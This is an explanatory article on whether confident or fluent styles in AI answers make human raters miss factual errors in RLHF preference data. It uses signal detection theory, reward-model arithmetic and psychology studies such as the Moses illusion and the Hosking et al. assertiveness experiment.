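# How the style of AI answers affects raters' ability to spot errors in preference data

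## What does it mean for style to hide errors from raters, and how is it measured?

Developers train language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, partly on human opinion. They pay raters (some papers say annotators, labelers or crowdworkers) to read two answers to the same question and pick the better one. The records of these choices are called preference data. Raters usually have no answer key and judge only what is on the screen, often under time pressure and sometimes on a subject they know little about.

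Two answers can make the same factual claims in different styles. One may be worded confidently and the other hedged with "I think", or one may fill a page with headings and bullet points where the other uses a sentence. If some of these features lead raters to overlook factual mistakes, preference data will record some wrong answers as the better ones, and a model trained on the data may learn both the style and the mistakes it hides. Measuring how often this happens requires defining the question carefully.

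### From votes to a trained model

The training method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert's (2025) textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes three steps. Developers start with a model that can already follow instructions. They then collect preference data and use it to train a second model, the reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. Finally, the first model generates many answers, the reward model scores each one, and developers adjust the first model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The reward model replaces the raters in this last step, so if it learned to reward something that raters had rewarded by mistake, the mistake applies to every answer it scores.

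To get from votes to scores, developers mostly use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula that turns pairwise choices into numbers. Suppose answer A has score r(A) and answer B has score r(B). The chance that a rater prefers A is then

P(A beats B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

The predicted chance that A beats B depends only on the difference between their scores. If the scores are equal, A wins 50% of the time. If A scores 1 point higher, it wins about 73% of the time, and if it scores 2 points higher, about 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded votes as probable as possible, by minimising the average of −log P(chosen beats rejected) over all the pairs. If A wins a share P of its comparisons with B, the gap that fits those results is ln(P / (1 − P)). So an answer that wins more than half of its comparisons with another gets the higher score,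 whatever the reason for its wins.

The formula has no term for whether an answer is true. Lambert points out that the chosen answer is often not correct, only better than the alternative, and that both may be wrong. Raters often record how strongly they prefer an answer on a five- or eight-point scale, but developers commonly reduce this to a win or loss before training. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that preference data are judgements and are less authoritative than the answers in a mathematical dataset, because a rater may reward a wrong answer for sounding confident.

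Developers now supplement RLHF by training directly on correctness where a program can check the answer, as in much of mathematics. Models also supply many of the preference judgements that people used to make, but Lambert says the leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage. The worry that style hides errors is most serious for questions that have a right answer that is hard to check, such as questions about history, medicine or the contents of a long document.

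### Three claims that sound alike

Someone who says that style distorts preference data could mean any of three things.

People who say that style hides errors might mean that raters like a certain style, but raters can like a style and still catch every error. Given two equally accurate answers, raters tend to choose the one that is, for example, longer or more assured, which is not necessarily a problem. The book chapter *Style and information* attributes the high scores of Meta's Llama 3 on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare answers from anonymous models, to the model's more entertaining personality, which the chapter counts as value delivered to users. Raters also differ in what they like. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) examined by hand 100 disagreements between raters in each of two datasets and attributed them to a range of sensible causes, including personal taste.

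A style hides errors if a smaller share of raters notice the same error when an answer is written in that style. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) reports that raters missed more errors in assertive answers. A style can hide errors even if raters dislike it. For example, a rater may find a long, dense answer tedious, skim it, and overlook a false date in the fourth paragraph, but still vote against the answer.

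The last claim is that training amplifies the effect, so it concerns models rather than raters. After RLHF, the model produces more of the style, or more errors of the kind raters overlook, than it did before. Whether this happens depends on what the reward model learns from the votes and how strongly developers optimize the model for high scores. Training can amplify a style just because raters like it, even if it doesn't hide errors. Lambert lists wordiness and formatting habits among the biases that can pass from preference data into a model, and a model can become wordier without its errors becoming harder to see.

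Each claim needs a different kind of experiment. To show that raters like a style, a researcher needs pairs of answers matched for accuracy. To show that raters miss errors in it, the researcher must already know where the errors are and present the same errors in more than one style. To show amplification, the researcher must compare models before and after training. Much confusion comes from readers treating evidence for one of these claims as evidence for another.

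### Hits, misses and false alarms

The obvious way to test whether style makes raters miss errors is to count the errors they flag in each style. If raters flag 60 of 100 wrong answers written plainly and only 40 of the same 100 written confidently, then the confident style hid 20 errors. This count measures the effect but doesn't explain it, because raters could flag fewer errors for either of two reasons that produce the same count.

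Psychologists met this problem long ago in hearing studies, where a listener who reports few faint tones may hear poorly or may just be reluctant to say "yes" when unsure. They solved it with signal detection theory. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) gives the standard method, which applies directly to raters who mark whether each answer contains an error. Flagging a wrong answer is a hit, letting it pass is a miss, and flagging a correct answer is a false alarm. Some papers on AI call a miss a "false positive" because the rater approved something false.

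The theory supposes that every answer arouses some amount of suspicion in the rater. Wrong answers arouse more on average, but the amounts vary, so some correct answers look fishier than some wrong ones. The rater flags an answer when suspicion passes a threshold. Picture two overlapping bell curves along a scale of suspicion, one for correct answers and one for wrong answers further to the right, with a vertical line at the threshold. Two quantities describe the picture:

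d' = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −0.5 × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. Sensitivity, d' (said "d-prime"), is the distance between the two curves in standard deviations. A rater with a d' of zero cannot tell wrong answers from correct ones. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the curves. A rater with a positive c needs a lot of suspicion before flagging anything, while one with a negative c needs only a little.

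In an invented experiment, raters judge 100 wrong and 100 correct answers. When the answers are written in a plain style, raters make 60 hits and 20 false alarms. When the style is confident, they make only 40 hits. The table shows two possible outcomes for the false alarms in the confident style.

| | Hits | False alarms | Judged correctly | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain style | 60 | 20 | 70% | 1.09 | 0.29 |
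| Confident style, 9 false alarms | 40 | 9 | 65.5% | 1.09 | 0.80 |
| Confident style, 20 false alarms | 40 | 20 | 60% | 0.59 | 0.55 |

With 9 false alarms, the raters have become more trusting of everything written confidently. They flag fewer wrong answers and fewer correct ones, but can tell the two apart as well as before. With 20 false alarms, the confident wording has made them worse at telling right from wrong, because they catch fewer errors than in plain style but wrongly flag correct answers just as often. The number of misses doesn't show which effect occurred, since it is 60 in both versions, and neither does the share of answers judged correctly, since it falls in both.

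In the table's version with 20 false alarms, c rises from 0.29 to 0.55 even though the raters' threshold has not moved relative to the correct answers. This is because c is measured from the midpoint between the curves for correct and wrong answers. The curve for wrong answers has moved closer to the curve for correct ones, which shifts the midpoint away from the threshold. The rise in c therefore doesn't show that these raters also became more reluctant to flag. It is best to look at d' before drawing any conclusion from c.

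Whether style shifts c or lowers d' affects which remedies would work. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026) summarises the theory that, in experiments with human observers, changing the payoffs moves c and leaves d' alone, while degrading the material lowers d'. So if confident answers merely make raters too trusting, a developer could warn them that many confident answers are wrong, or pay a bonus for each error caught. If raters have lost the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, the same warning would make them flag more of everything, correct answers included, and they would need better information or more time instead. Stanislaw and Todorov give the example of quality inspectors, who often catch fewer faulty items as a shift goes on, usually because their criterion has moved and not because their eyes have tired. Managers adopted remedies on that basis, which would have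 failed if the problem had been sensitivity.

Studies can mistake general wariness for a better ability to tell true from false. Bad News is an online game meant to make players better at spotting fake news, and early evaluations looked encouraging. In *Re-examining the bad news game*, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham re-analysed the existing experiments with signal detection methods. In all but two cases, they found that players had become warier of headlines in general but no better at telling true ones from false. Because warier players also reject more fake headlines, counting only the fake ones they caught would have shown an improvement.

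A recent experiment with AI judges shows the same separation more clearly. In *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), five language models audited restaurant recommendations, some of which broke one of the customer's requirements. The recommendation and the evidence stayed the same while the researchers attached increasingly elaborate accounts of how carefully someone had checked it. As the accounts grew, accuracy fell from 0.80 to 0.70 because the judges wrongly rejected more good recommendations, with the false-alarm rate rising from 39% to 60%. They still caught at least 99% of the bad ones, and d' stayed between about 2.3 and 2.7. This is the reverse of the effect people fear in human raters, though it tells us little about them directly, since the judges were models and the evidence that exposed each error was always in view. A researcher with only the accuracy figures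 would have concluded that the judges had become worse at telling good recommendations from bad ones, when they had only become more inclined to reject.

According to Stanislaw and Todorov, d' is independent of the rater's readiness to flag only if both curves are bell-shaped and equally wide. Yes-or-no flags cannot show whether they are, so raters have to give graded answers, such as a score from 1 to 6 for how sure they are that something is wrong. Equal width is the more doubtful assumption. Cacioli, who applied the full theory to three language models answering factual questions, found unequal widths in all 42 conditions and notes a similar pattern in human recognition memory. When the widths differ, a change in the threshold alone can raise or lower d', so a small change in d' alongside a large change in c may not reflect a real change in raters' ability to spot errors.

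Sample size is another problem. With 100 answers of each kind and independent judgements, the standard error of each d' in the table is about 0.2. The fall in hits from 60 to 40 is nearly three standard errors, which is hard to attribute to chance. The fall in d' from 1.09 to 0.59 is a large effect, but it is slightly less than two standard errors. A modest study can therefore provide strong evidence that a style goes with more misses, but not enough evidence to explain why.

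Raters' sensitivity (d') can be low because the text contains little evidence of an error or because they fail to use the evidence it does contain. *Beyond pass or fail* (Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues, 2026) asked people to pick out which of two short texts an AI had written. Their d' was 1.36 when the AI was GPT-4 and 0.77 when it was the newer GPT-5. But a simple statistical model using features such as punctuation and typing errors still told the GPT-5 texts from the human ones with 92.5% accuracy, so the texts contained information that people did not use. Factual errors also differ in how much evidence the text provides. A rater can in principle catch an arithmetic error from the text alone, whereas an invented court case may look real to anyone who does not search for it. If an experimenter changes only the style and not the claims, both versions contain the same evidence of the error,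 and a drop in d' means that raters made worse use of it. Changes in tone can be an exception, because if a model tends to hedge when it is wrong, removing the hedges also removes evidence of the error.

### What a missed error is worth in training

Suppose a wrong answer in an attractive style meets a correct answer in a plain one. Let h be the chance that the rater notices the error. If they notice it, the wrong answer loses. If they don't, they see two apparently correct answers and choose the attractive one 60% of the time. The wrong answer therefore wins with probability

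0.6 × (1 − h).

When raters notice 60% of such errors, the wrong answer wins 24% of its comparisons. It wins 36% when they notice 40%, and 54% when they notice 10%. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, these win rates correspond to reward gaps of −1.15, −0.58 and +0.16. The break-even point is where raters notice about 17% of the errors (h = 1/6). Below that rate, the wrong answer earns the higher reward, and training pushes the model toward that answer.

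The 60% is only an illustration, but under this formula the wrong answer wins more than half the time only if raters both like its style and miss errors. If they had no liking for the style, the wrong answer would win 0.5 × (1 − h) of the time, which can never exceed one half, so missed errors alone could remove the penalty for being wrong but not create an advantage. Liking the style isn't enough either, as long as raters catch the errors and care about them. The more raters like the style, the more errors they must catch to keep the wrong answer from winning more than half the time. If they chose the attractive style 75% of the time, the break-even point would rise to catching one error in three.

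When h falls from 0.6 to 0.4, it is still well above the break-even point and the correct answer still wins, but the penalty for the error drops by half, from 1.15 to 0.58. The model is trained to maximise the total score, so any other feature that adds more than 0.58, such as a friendlier tone or a more complete-looking list, can now make up for a factual mistake.

The calculation so far also overstates the raters' accuracy, because it assumes that they never wrongly flag the plain correct answer. Suppose instead that they do so 20% of the time, as in the table, independently of whether they flag the other answer. If they pick the unflagged answer when exactly one is flagged, and otherwise follow their 60–40 preference, the wrong answer wins with probability 0.68 − 0.56h. At h = 0.4 that is 46% instead of 36%, and the break-even value of h rises from 17% to about 32%.

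False alarms, where raters flag correct answers as wrong, also matter for an attractive style such as confidence. If confidence makes raters more trusting in general, they also wrongly flag fewer correct answers, and a confident tone gains reward whether or not the answer is right. If it makes raters worse at telling right answers from wrong ones while the false alarm rate stays the same, the benefit goes to the wrong answers. A reward model trained on either set of votes can learn to favour confidence, but only in the second case has the style made right and wrong answers harder to tell apart.

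If a fixed share of votes flipped at random, the reward gaps would shrink, but the better answer would still come out ahead as long as fewer than half of the votes flipped. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested the effect of wrong votes by deliberately swapping labels in a preference dataset and training reward models on the result. Halving the average gap between chosen and rejected answers took swaps in about 16% of the pairs for a small model and 33% for a larger one. With 30% of labels swapped, the signal nearly vanished when the swaps fell on the closest pairs, but survived largely intact when they fell on the clearest ones. Errors that a style conceals differ from random flips because they all favour the same style, so collecting more votes of the same kind would make the estimate more precise without removing the bias. These errors are also plausibly concentrated in close pairs,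 where a persuasive answer with one false detail is compared with a duller answer without it.

Wu's experiment also suggests that developers might not notice wrong labels. They usually check a reward model by measuring how often it agrees with held-out votes. When 10% of the labels were swapped at random, the small reward model's agreement fell by only 0.9 percentage points. If raters also missed errors when casting the held-out votes, a reward model that repeats their mistakes will score well on this check.

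### What a preference vote leaves out

This arithmetic depends on h, which ordinary preference data do not contain. A rater who votes for a wrong answer may have missed the error, or may have seen it and not minded. Someone who wants a recipe could reasonably prefer the clearer answer even though it gets the origin of the dish wrong.

Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, express this ambiguity mathematically. They model a rater's feedback as a sum over the features the rater *believes* an answer has, each weighted by how much the rater values it. Their opening example comes from an experiment in which people trained a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball. The hand sometimes hovered between the ball and the camera, and the evaluators, who correctly valued grasping, rewarded it because they mistakenly believed it had grasped the ball.

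Votes alone may not show whether a rater missed an error or saw it and did not care. Suppose two raters both give confident wording a value of 0.4 on the Bradley-Terry scale. The first cares a great deal about accuracy but misses the error in the confident answer and believes both answers are correct. The second spots the error but does not care about accuracy. Both prefer the confident answer 60% of the time, so more votes on the same pair would not tell them apart. Lang and Forré conclude that inferring evaluators' values from their feedback requires a model of what they believed. This matters to developers because clearer instructions about the importance of accuracy might well change the second rater's votes but could do little for the first, who already cared about accuracy.

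Wu's study gives some reason to doubt that asking raters to explain their choices reveals what they noticed. Fifty people recruited online chose between pairs of AI answers and then explained their choices. On some trials, the explanation page showed the answer they had rejected as if it were the one they had picked. Participants did not report the swap in 91% of the 200 swapped trials. One participant had chosen a reasonable account of why Lucifer is called the morning star. When shown the other answer, which describes Lucifer as a planet, the participant praised it as specific and accurate. This is a small study of whether people remember their own choices, and it does not directly test whether they notice factual errors. Still, if raters can fluently defend an answer they voted against, an explanation written after the vote is weak evidence of what they had noticed when they voted.

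Reading records might also help show whether raters missed an error or saw it and did not mind. The dataset behind *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) pairs each vote with a mouse-tracking record of how the rater read the answers. If a rater seems never to have reached the false sentence, they probably missed the error, although a rater who read the sentence may have missed it too. Researchers could also compare votes cast with and without the relevant knowledge. *RLHS* (2025) proves that, under an idealised model of how people choose, showing evaluators an answer's later consequences can bring their votes arbitrarily close to those of a fully informed judge. For factual errors, researchers could simply point out the false sentence and ask the rater to vote again. A rater who keeps the same vote evidently does not mind the error. One who switches had probably missed it, though being told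 about a mistake may also make it seem more important.

The most direct remedy is to ask raters about errors separately from preference, using both correct answers and answers with known errors. Even then, what raters flag depends on more than the errors they notice. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* suggests that a quick first impression of an answer may influence how raters judge each type of error, so that someone who has decided an answer is bad more readily finds faults in it. In signal detection terms, that would be a shift in criterion caused by how the answer looks, and a test could detect it only by including correct answers written in the same style.

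## Why might style change what a reader notices?

Psychologists studied why people accept false statements before chatbots existed, and four of their explanations could apply to raters. Readers may take ease of reading as a sign of truth, take confidence as a sign of knowledge, let one good impression influence how they judge the rest, or avoid the effort of checking. The explanations differ in whether they predict a shifted criterion (c), lower sensitivity (d') or less checking.

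### Ease of reading

Processing fluency is how easy something feels to take in. Reber and Schwarz (1999), in *Effects of perceptual fluency on judgments of truth*, showed 229 undergraduates 32 statements of the form "Osorno is in Chile" and asked whether each was true. Half concerned well-known cities and half obscure ones. Some statements appeared in blue or red, which stand out on a white screen, and others in green, yellow or light blue, which are harder to read. The students judged the harder-to-read statements true about as often as chance would predict, and the easier-to-read ones significantly more often. The effect was small, about 0.13 standard deviations.

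Text colour is unrelated to where a city is, so readers who treat ease as a sign of truth should shift their criterion and accept more statements, both true and false. People seem able to unlearn this habit. In *The differential effects of fluency due to repetition*, Silva, Garcia-Marques and Mello (2016) taught participants to associate ease with falsehood, and found the usual link between ease and truth harder to reverse when the ease came from repetition than when it came from colour contrast.

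A shifted criterion leaves raters able to tell right from wrong within each style, but it can mislead them when they compare answers in different styles, as they often do in preference data. In the earlier invented example, raters had a d' of 1.09 in both styles but trusted confident answers more. Suppose they choose whichever answer seems less suspicious. When a wrong and a correct answer share a style, they choose the correct one about 78% of the time. When the wrong answer is confident and the correct one plain, that falls to about 66%.

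### The Moses illusion

When asked "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the Ark?", people usually answer "two", even when they know the story is about Noah. The best-supported explanation is that readers compare a sentence with memory only roughly, and look closely only if something seems wrong. They miss the error because Moses resembles Noah. Both are Old Testament figures who received commands from God, and both stories involve water. If the question names Nixon instead, people notice the error. Many of a language model's factual mistakes probably resemble the Moses error, such as crediting a real author with a colleague's book, because models produce words that fit their context.

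The illusion is robust. Speckmann and Unkelbach (2020), in *Moses, money, and multiple-choice*, gave 98 students 40 trivia questions, half of them distorted in this way. The students knew that some questions might have no answer, and they could always choose "can't say". They still gave the "Moses" answer to 49% of the distorted questions. They correctly chose "can't say" for 39% of the distorted questions and wrongly chose it for 11% of the sound ones. Treating these two "can't say" rates as hit and false-alarm rates gives a d' of about 1.0 and a c of about 0.8, so the students had some ability to spot the distortions but objected only when they were very suspicious. Some misses must reflect ignorance, since a similar group of students knew only about 70% of the underlying facts.

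Style may change the size of the illusion, but this is less certain. Song and Schwarz (2008), in *Fluency and the Detection of Misleading Questions*, asked 32 undergraduates the Moses question in either a plain black font or a grey, script-like font that was harder to read. In the plain font, 15 of 17 (88%) answered "two", compared with 8 of 15 (53%) in the harder font. A second experiment asked 60 students what swallowed Joshua in the Bible, when the man was really Jonah. The share who named a whale or fish was 47% with the plain font and 23% with the harder one.

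In the first experiment, the harder font also cut correct answers to an ordinary question about Switzerland from 88% to 53%. Song and Schwarz conclude that hard reading makes people distrust the first answer that comes to mind, which helps when that answer is wrong but hurts when it is right. This resembles a shifted criterion, but the data cannot confirm it. Nobody reading either font called the Switzerland question malformed, and d' cannot be calculated from a false-alarm rate of zero.

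Later evidence has weakened the broader theory that hard-to-read text makes people think more carefully. The best-known support for it was an experiment in which 40 Princeton students tried three maths problems with tempting wrong answers. Those who read the problems in a hard-to-read font solved 2.45 on average, compared with 1.90 for the others. *Disfluent Fonts Don’t Help People Solve Math Problems* (Meyer, Frederick and colleagues, 2015) pooled that experiment with 16 attempts to repeat it. Across more than 7,300 people, the average number solved was 1.42 in hard-to-read fonts and 1.43 in normal ones.

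The pooled analysis undermines the mechanism that Song and Schwarz proposed, but it does not test the Moses result, because a maths problem contains no false premise to notice. Sirota, Theodoropoulou and Juanchich (2021), in *Disfluent fonts do not help people to solve math and non-math problems*, used verbal trick problems, which are closer to the Moses question, and again found no benefit from a hard-to-read font among 310 people.

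Meyer and colleagues also put the Moses question to 539 people waiting for fireworks in Boston, and 69% answered "two" in the normal font against 66% in the hard one. With a sample of that size, the margin of error is about 8 percentage points, so a drop as large as the original experiment's 35 points is very unlikely under those conditions. But a small preregistered replication by four student researchers, *Replication of Fluency and the detection of misleading questions* (Allen, Kwon and colleagues, 2024), found a larger drop. Among 51 people online, 92% answered "two" in the easy font and 69% in the hard one (p = 0.04).

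The results may conflict because both experiments that found an effect on the Moses question included a warning that some questions might be malformed, while the Boston survey did not. A hard-to-read font may give readers a vague sense that something is wrong, which they can act on only if they know the question itself could be at fault. Raters who are looking for errors are more like the warned participants. This explanation is a guess, and the positive results come from small samples.

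Fonts are a poor stand-in for the style of AI answers, which usually appear in the same typeface. Sentence structure may matter more. Speckmann and Unkelbach recount that in the original 1981 research, people missed 52% of the distortions in questions. They missed 27% when the wrong name opened a statement ("Moses took two animals of each kind on the Ark") that they had to mark true or false. The researchers changed the task along with the wording, so the wording may not explain the whole difference. Still, if putting a detail in the middle of a sentence makes readers less likely to examine it, style would lower d' for that detail.

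### Confidence as a sign of knowledge

People often treat a speaker's confidence as evidence that the speaker knows the subject, a shortcut called the confidence heuristic. Price and Stone (2004) asked participants to compare two imaginary financial advisers, who each estimated the probability that various stocks would rise. One gave moderate probabilities, while the other gave probabilities more extreme than the results justified. Participants tended to prefer the overconfident adviser and to think that adviser knew more and made more correct predictions. Yet if one adviser gives a stock a 70% chance of rising and the other gives it 90%, both are predicting a rise, so the more confident adviser is no more likely to be correct.

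Judging accuracy by confidence is reasonable when people who know more also sound surer. If a model sounds equally sure whether it is right or wrong, raters learn nothing about accuracy from its confidence, which only lowers their threshold for trusting an answer. If the model sounds surer when it is wrong, raters who rely on its tone will also become worse at telling correct answers from incorrect ones.

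Confidence can also backfire. Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues (2007) found that mock jurors believed a confident witness more until they learned that the witness had got a detail wrong. They then put more trust in a witness who had made a mistake but had been unsure about it. A confident tone would therefore make a rater trust an answer more only until the rater catches an error in it.

### One good impression colours the rest

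The halo effect is the tendency for one strong impression to spread to judgements of other qualities. In a well-known example, *The Doctor Fox Lecture* (1973), Naftulin, Ware and Donnelly hired an actor, introduced him as Dr. Myron L. Fox, and coached him to lecture on game theory in medical education. His talk was charming and funny, but full of contradictions, invented words and irrelevant remarks. The 55 listeners, mostly mental-health professionals and educators, saw it live or on film and rated it largely favourably.

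A halo effect would shift raters' criterion, making them more willing to accept every claim in an answer they like, whether or not it is true. The effect should be strongest when raters know little about the subject, as Dr. Fox's listeners did, because they have little else to judge the answer by.

The study had no comparison group that heard a sensible lecture, or the same nonsense delivered dully, so it cannot show how much the lecturer's charm contributed to the ratings. Favourable ratings also don't prove that the audience was fooled. When Peer and Babad (2014) showed the original film to new groups of students, they again rated it well but, when asked directly, did not report having learned much. A preference vote would have recorded that they liked the lecture, but not that they noticed it was empty.

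### The cost of checking

A rater can judge an answer's prose while reading it, but has to stop and search to confirm a date or a quotation. Raters paid by the task have a reason to check only the answers that look doubtful, and a polished answer may not look doubtful.

Suppose that raters who check an answer catch 90% of errors and wrongly flag 5% of correct answers, while those who don't check catch 20% and wrongly flag 20%. If raters check half of the plainly written answers, they catch 55% of the errors overall. If they check only a fifth of the polished answers, they catch 34%. Their false alarms also rise from 12.5% to 17%, and their measured sensitivity (d') falls from about 1.3 to 0.5. Raters would appear to have become worse at spotting errors, even though their ability hadn't changed. To distinguish less checking from lower ability, a researcher needs a record of what raters did,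 such as how long they spent and whether they searched.

Paying people to be accurate seems to help only a little, which suggests that lack of effort is not the whole explanation. In two further experiments, Speckmann and Unkelbach let participants win or lose money on their answers, and found that this reduced the Moses illusion only slightly. In *Cognitive Biases*, Enke, Gneezy and colleagues tested much larger rewards on 1,236 college students in Nairobi, using four well-known reasoning errors. Very high stakes made the students take 40% longer but improved their performance only mildly or not at all. By contrast, Sirota and colleagues found that telling people to pay attention and reflect substantially raised their scores on the verbal trick problems, perhaps because the instruction hinted at a catch. These studies tested the effect of thinking harder, though, and a bonus might do more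 for raters if it led them to look things up.

Readers who miss an error may still sense that something is wrong. In *Moses illusions, fast and slow*, Beucler, Voudouri and De Neys (2025) made participants answer trivia questions quickly while doing a second task, then let them reconsider without time pressure. Some people spotted false premises in the questions without needing time to deliberate. Those who missed them were less confident in their answers, even when rushed. If raters have similar doubts, asking how sure they are that an answer is correct would capture information that a vote leaves out.

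Whether a rater checks a claim they doubt may depend on motivation. Sirota, Juanchich and Holford (2023) argue in *Rationally Irrational* that people who detect an error in their own reasoning then decide whether to correct it. A rater who senses that a date is wrong may similarly decide whether to look it up.

### What three chatbot evaluators overlooked

All four explanations come from research on people reading or listening to other people's words. *Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025) observed people judging chatbot answers. The participants were the research team itself, four doctoral candidates and two professors working on communication technologies. One collected the answers, three evaluated them without knowing which chatbot had written which, and two analysts made their own assessments before studying the evaluators' scores and comments.

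Over three rounds, the team put 23 questions to chatbots including ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and LeChat. In the first two rounds, the evaluators scored qualities such as correctness and relevance from 1 to 5. In the third, they reported errors in answers to questions with false premises, such as one about changes made by a nonexistent UNESCO charter.

The evaluators often rewarded length and the number of references, regardless of the references' quality. They rarely reported irrelevant material, such as LeChat's recommendation of cherry blossom festivals for a trip to Japan in mid-May, when the blossom is over in most areas. When DeepSeek planned a train journey, one evaluator gave it the lowest score for relevance because it included no actual timetable, another gave it a middling score for much the same reason, and the third gave it the top score without comment. The evaluators also confused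 the qualities they were scoring, such as by treating correctness as depth, which is consistent with a halo effect.

The analysts' clearest example of a missed error is debatable. Gemini correctly said that the UNESCO charter did not exist, then listed changes that UNESCO had made in the same field. None of the evaluators objected. The analysts considered the list misleading speculation, but a reader could reasonably find it helpful. Because no answer key was set in advance, evaluators who simply disagreed with the analysts may appear to have missed an error.

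Oliveira and colleagues conclude that errors become harder to recognise as answers become more fluent. They cannot establish this, because they never presented the same errors in more and less fluent versions. They also cannot show that evaluators grew less careful over time, because the questions and scoring forms changed between rounds. Nor can they estimate how often ordinary raters miss errors, because they had only three evaluators, all of whom were colleagues of the analysts and reported heavy mental strain. Reading the scores and comments closely can still show what kinds of thing people let pass and what they say they are rewarding, which can suggest features of style to vary in an experiment. The study also gives some reason to doubt that expertise is enough to keep raters from missing errors, since these evaluators were AI researchers who knew the purpose of the exercise.

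## Do raters miss more errors when an answer sounds sure?

The main experiment on this question is in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, by Tom Hosking, Phil Blunsom and Max Bartolo. Their paid raters flagged fewer factual errors in assertive answers than in cautious ones, although the researchers themselves found more in the assertive answers. The published figures don't show whether a confident tone made the raters worse at telling right from wrong or only more trusting.

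### A hidden instruction to sound sure

The researchers gave five language models three kinds of task: summarising a news article, writing a product description and explaining how to do something. They added one of four style instructions to some prompts, and raters never saw these instructions. The instructions were to answer authoritatively and persuasively, as if the model knew the subject very well; to sound cautious and uncertain, as if the topic were unfamiliar; to use simple language; or to use complex language. A baseline set of answers had no extra instruction. The models wrote 1,500 answers in all.

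Three separate groups from the recruitment site Prolific judged the answers. One group marked whether each answer contained any of seven kinds of error, including factual mistakes. A second scored overall quality from 1 to 5, by whatever standards they thought important. A third rated how assertive and how complex each answer was, which confirmed that the instructions had worked. Because a model might make more mistakes when told to sound sure, the researchers labelled 300 answers for each kind of error themselves and used these labels as an expert standard. The rates below exclude refusals.

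| Instruction | Crowd found a factual error | Experts found a factual error | Largest share of errors the crowd can have caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 57% |
| None (baseline) | 4.3% | 20.3% | 21% |
| Sound assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 9% |

The last column divides the crowd's rate by the experts' rate. If every error the crowd flagged in the baseline answers was real, the crowd caught 4.3 of the 20.3 errors in every 100 answers, or 21%. Any false alarms would lower that share, so the crowd missed at least 79% of the errors in baseline answers and at least 91% in assertive ones.

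Raters were told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, but they can't have looked up much. They earned £0.60 for each pair of answers, at a median rate of more than £13 an hour, so a typical rater spent less than three minutes checking two answers for seven kinds of error.

The crowd also missed errors that were visible on the screen, so lack of time to search doesn't fully explain the misses. These were inconsistency errors, where an answer misreports something in the prompt, as when a summary changes a figure from the article. By the same division, the crowd caught at most 58% of these errors in cautious answers, 33% in baseline answers and 13% in assertive ones.

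### Fewer flags need not mean poorer judgement

The crowd's rates are overall rates, which mix hits with false alarms. Suppose that raters' sensitivity (d') was 1.0 in every style and that only their threshold for flagging moved. Measure the threshold in standard deviations above the average suspicion that a correct answer arouses. At a threshold of 2.08, the crowd flags 14.0% of wrong answers and 1.88% of correct ones. In the baseline, where 20.3% of answers are wrong, that gives

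0.203 × 14.0% + 0.797 × 1.88% = 4.3%,

which is the rate in the study. Thresholds of 1.69 for cautious answers and 2.48 for assertive ones reproduce the other two rates. There is nothing special about 1.0, since any constant d' would work with different thresholds.

The same three rates would also result if the threshold stayed at 2.08 and only sensitivity changed. In that case, d' would be about 1.9 for cautious answers, 1.0 for the baseline and 0.2 for assertive answers.

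| Instruction | Only the threshold moves: hits | Only the threshold moves: false alarms | Only sensitivity changes: hits | Only sensitivity changes: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound cautious | 25% | 4.6% | 44% | 1.9% |
| None (baseline) | 14% | 1.9% | 14% | 1.9% |
| Sound assertive | 7% | 0.7% | 3% | 1.9% |

An assertive tone doesn't affect raters' ability to tell wrong answers from correct ones under the first account, but almost destroys it under the second. The published rates aren't enough to tell which account is right, and the truth may be a mixture of the two.

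The evidence that raters miss more errors in assertive answers is stronger. If the expert labels are correct, at least 22 of every 100 assertive answers contained an error that the crowd missed, compared with at most about 20 of every 100 baseline answers. The share of errors missed also rises on both accounts. It could have stayed the same only if raters were much better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones when the answers were assertive, which is hard to believe.

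The study's figures for formatting errors, meaning failures to follow a requested length or layout, slightly support a moving threshold. The experts found no such errors in the baseline or assertive answers they labelled, but the crowd flagged them in 3.2% of baseline answers and 2.0% of assertive ones. The crowd flagged 9.0% of cautious answers, and the experts flagged 4.2%. If the expert labels are right, the crowd's false-alarm rate was at least 5% for cautious answers and fell as answers became more assertive, as it would if raters were becoming more trusting. The evidence is thin because the experts labelled only about 60 answers in each style, and they could easily have found no errors in 60 answers even if the true rate were a few per cent.

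A direct test may be possible, because Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo released the crowd's individual ratings with the code for *human-feedback-paper*. Matching those ratings to the expert labels for each answer would separate hits from false alarms. The estimate of d' would still be rough, since the experts found only about 14 factual errors in the assertive answers they checked.

The individual ratings would help for another reason. Four raters judged each answer, and the researchers used the majority view, counting a tie as half a flag. Majority voting hides errors that only a minority notices. If each rater independently had a 20% chance of catching an error, the combined vote would catch about 10% of errors, and if each rater's chance fell to 10%, it would catch about 3%. So the table probably makes individual raters look less observant than they were, and it may exaggerate how much the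 assertive tone affected them. This matters for preference data in which a single person judges each pair.

### The instruction changed more than the tone

The cautious and assertive answers did not contain the same errors, because the models wrote a new answer for each instruction. When asked how to make sloe gin, one model gave a recipe under the baseline and assertive conditions. When told to sound unsure, it said it didn't know much about sloe gin and described how people make ordinary gin instead. The cautious instruction also raised refusals from 3.5% to 24%. Among the remaining answers, the cautious ones still tended to be shorter and make fewer factual claims. Perhaps their errors were also easier to spot, in which case tone would explain less of the difference in how many errors raters missed.

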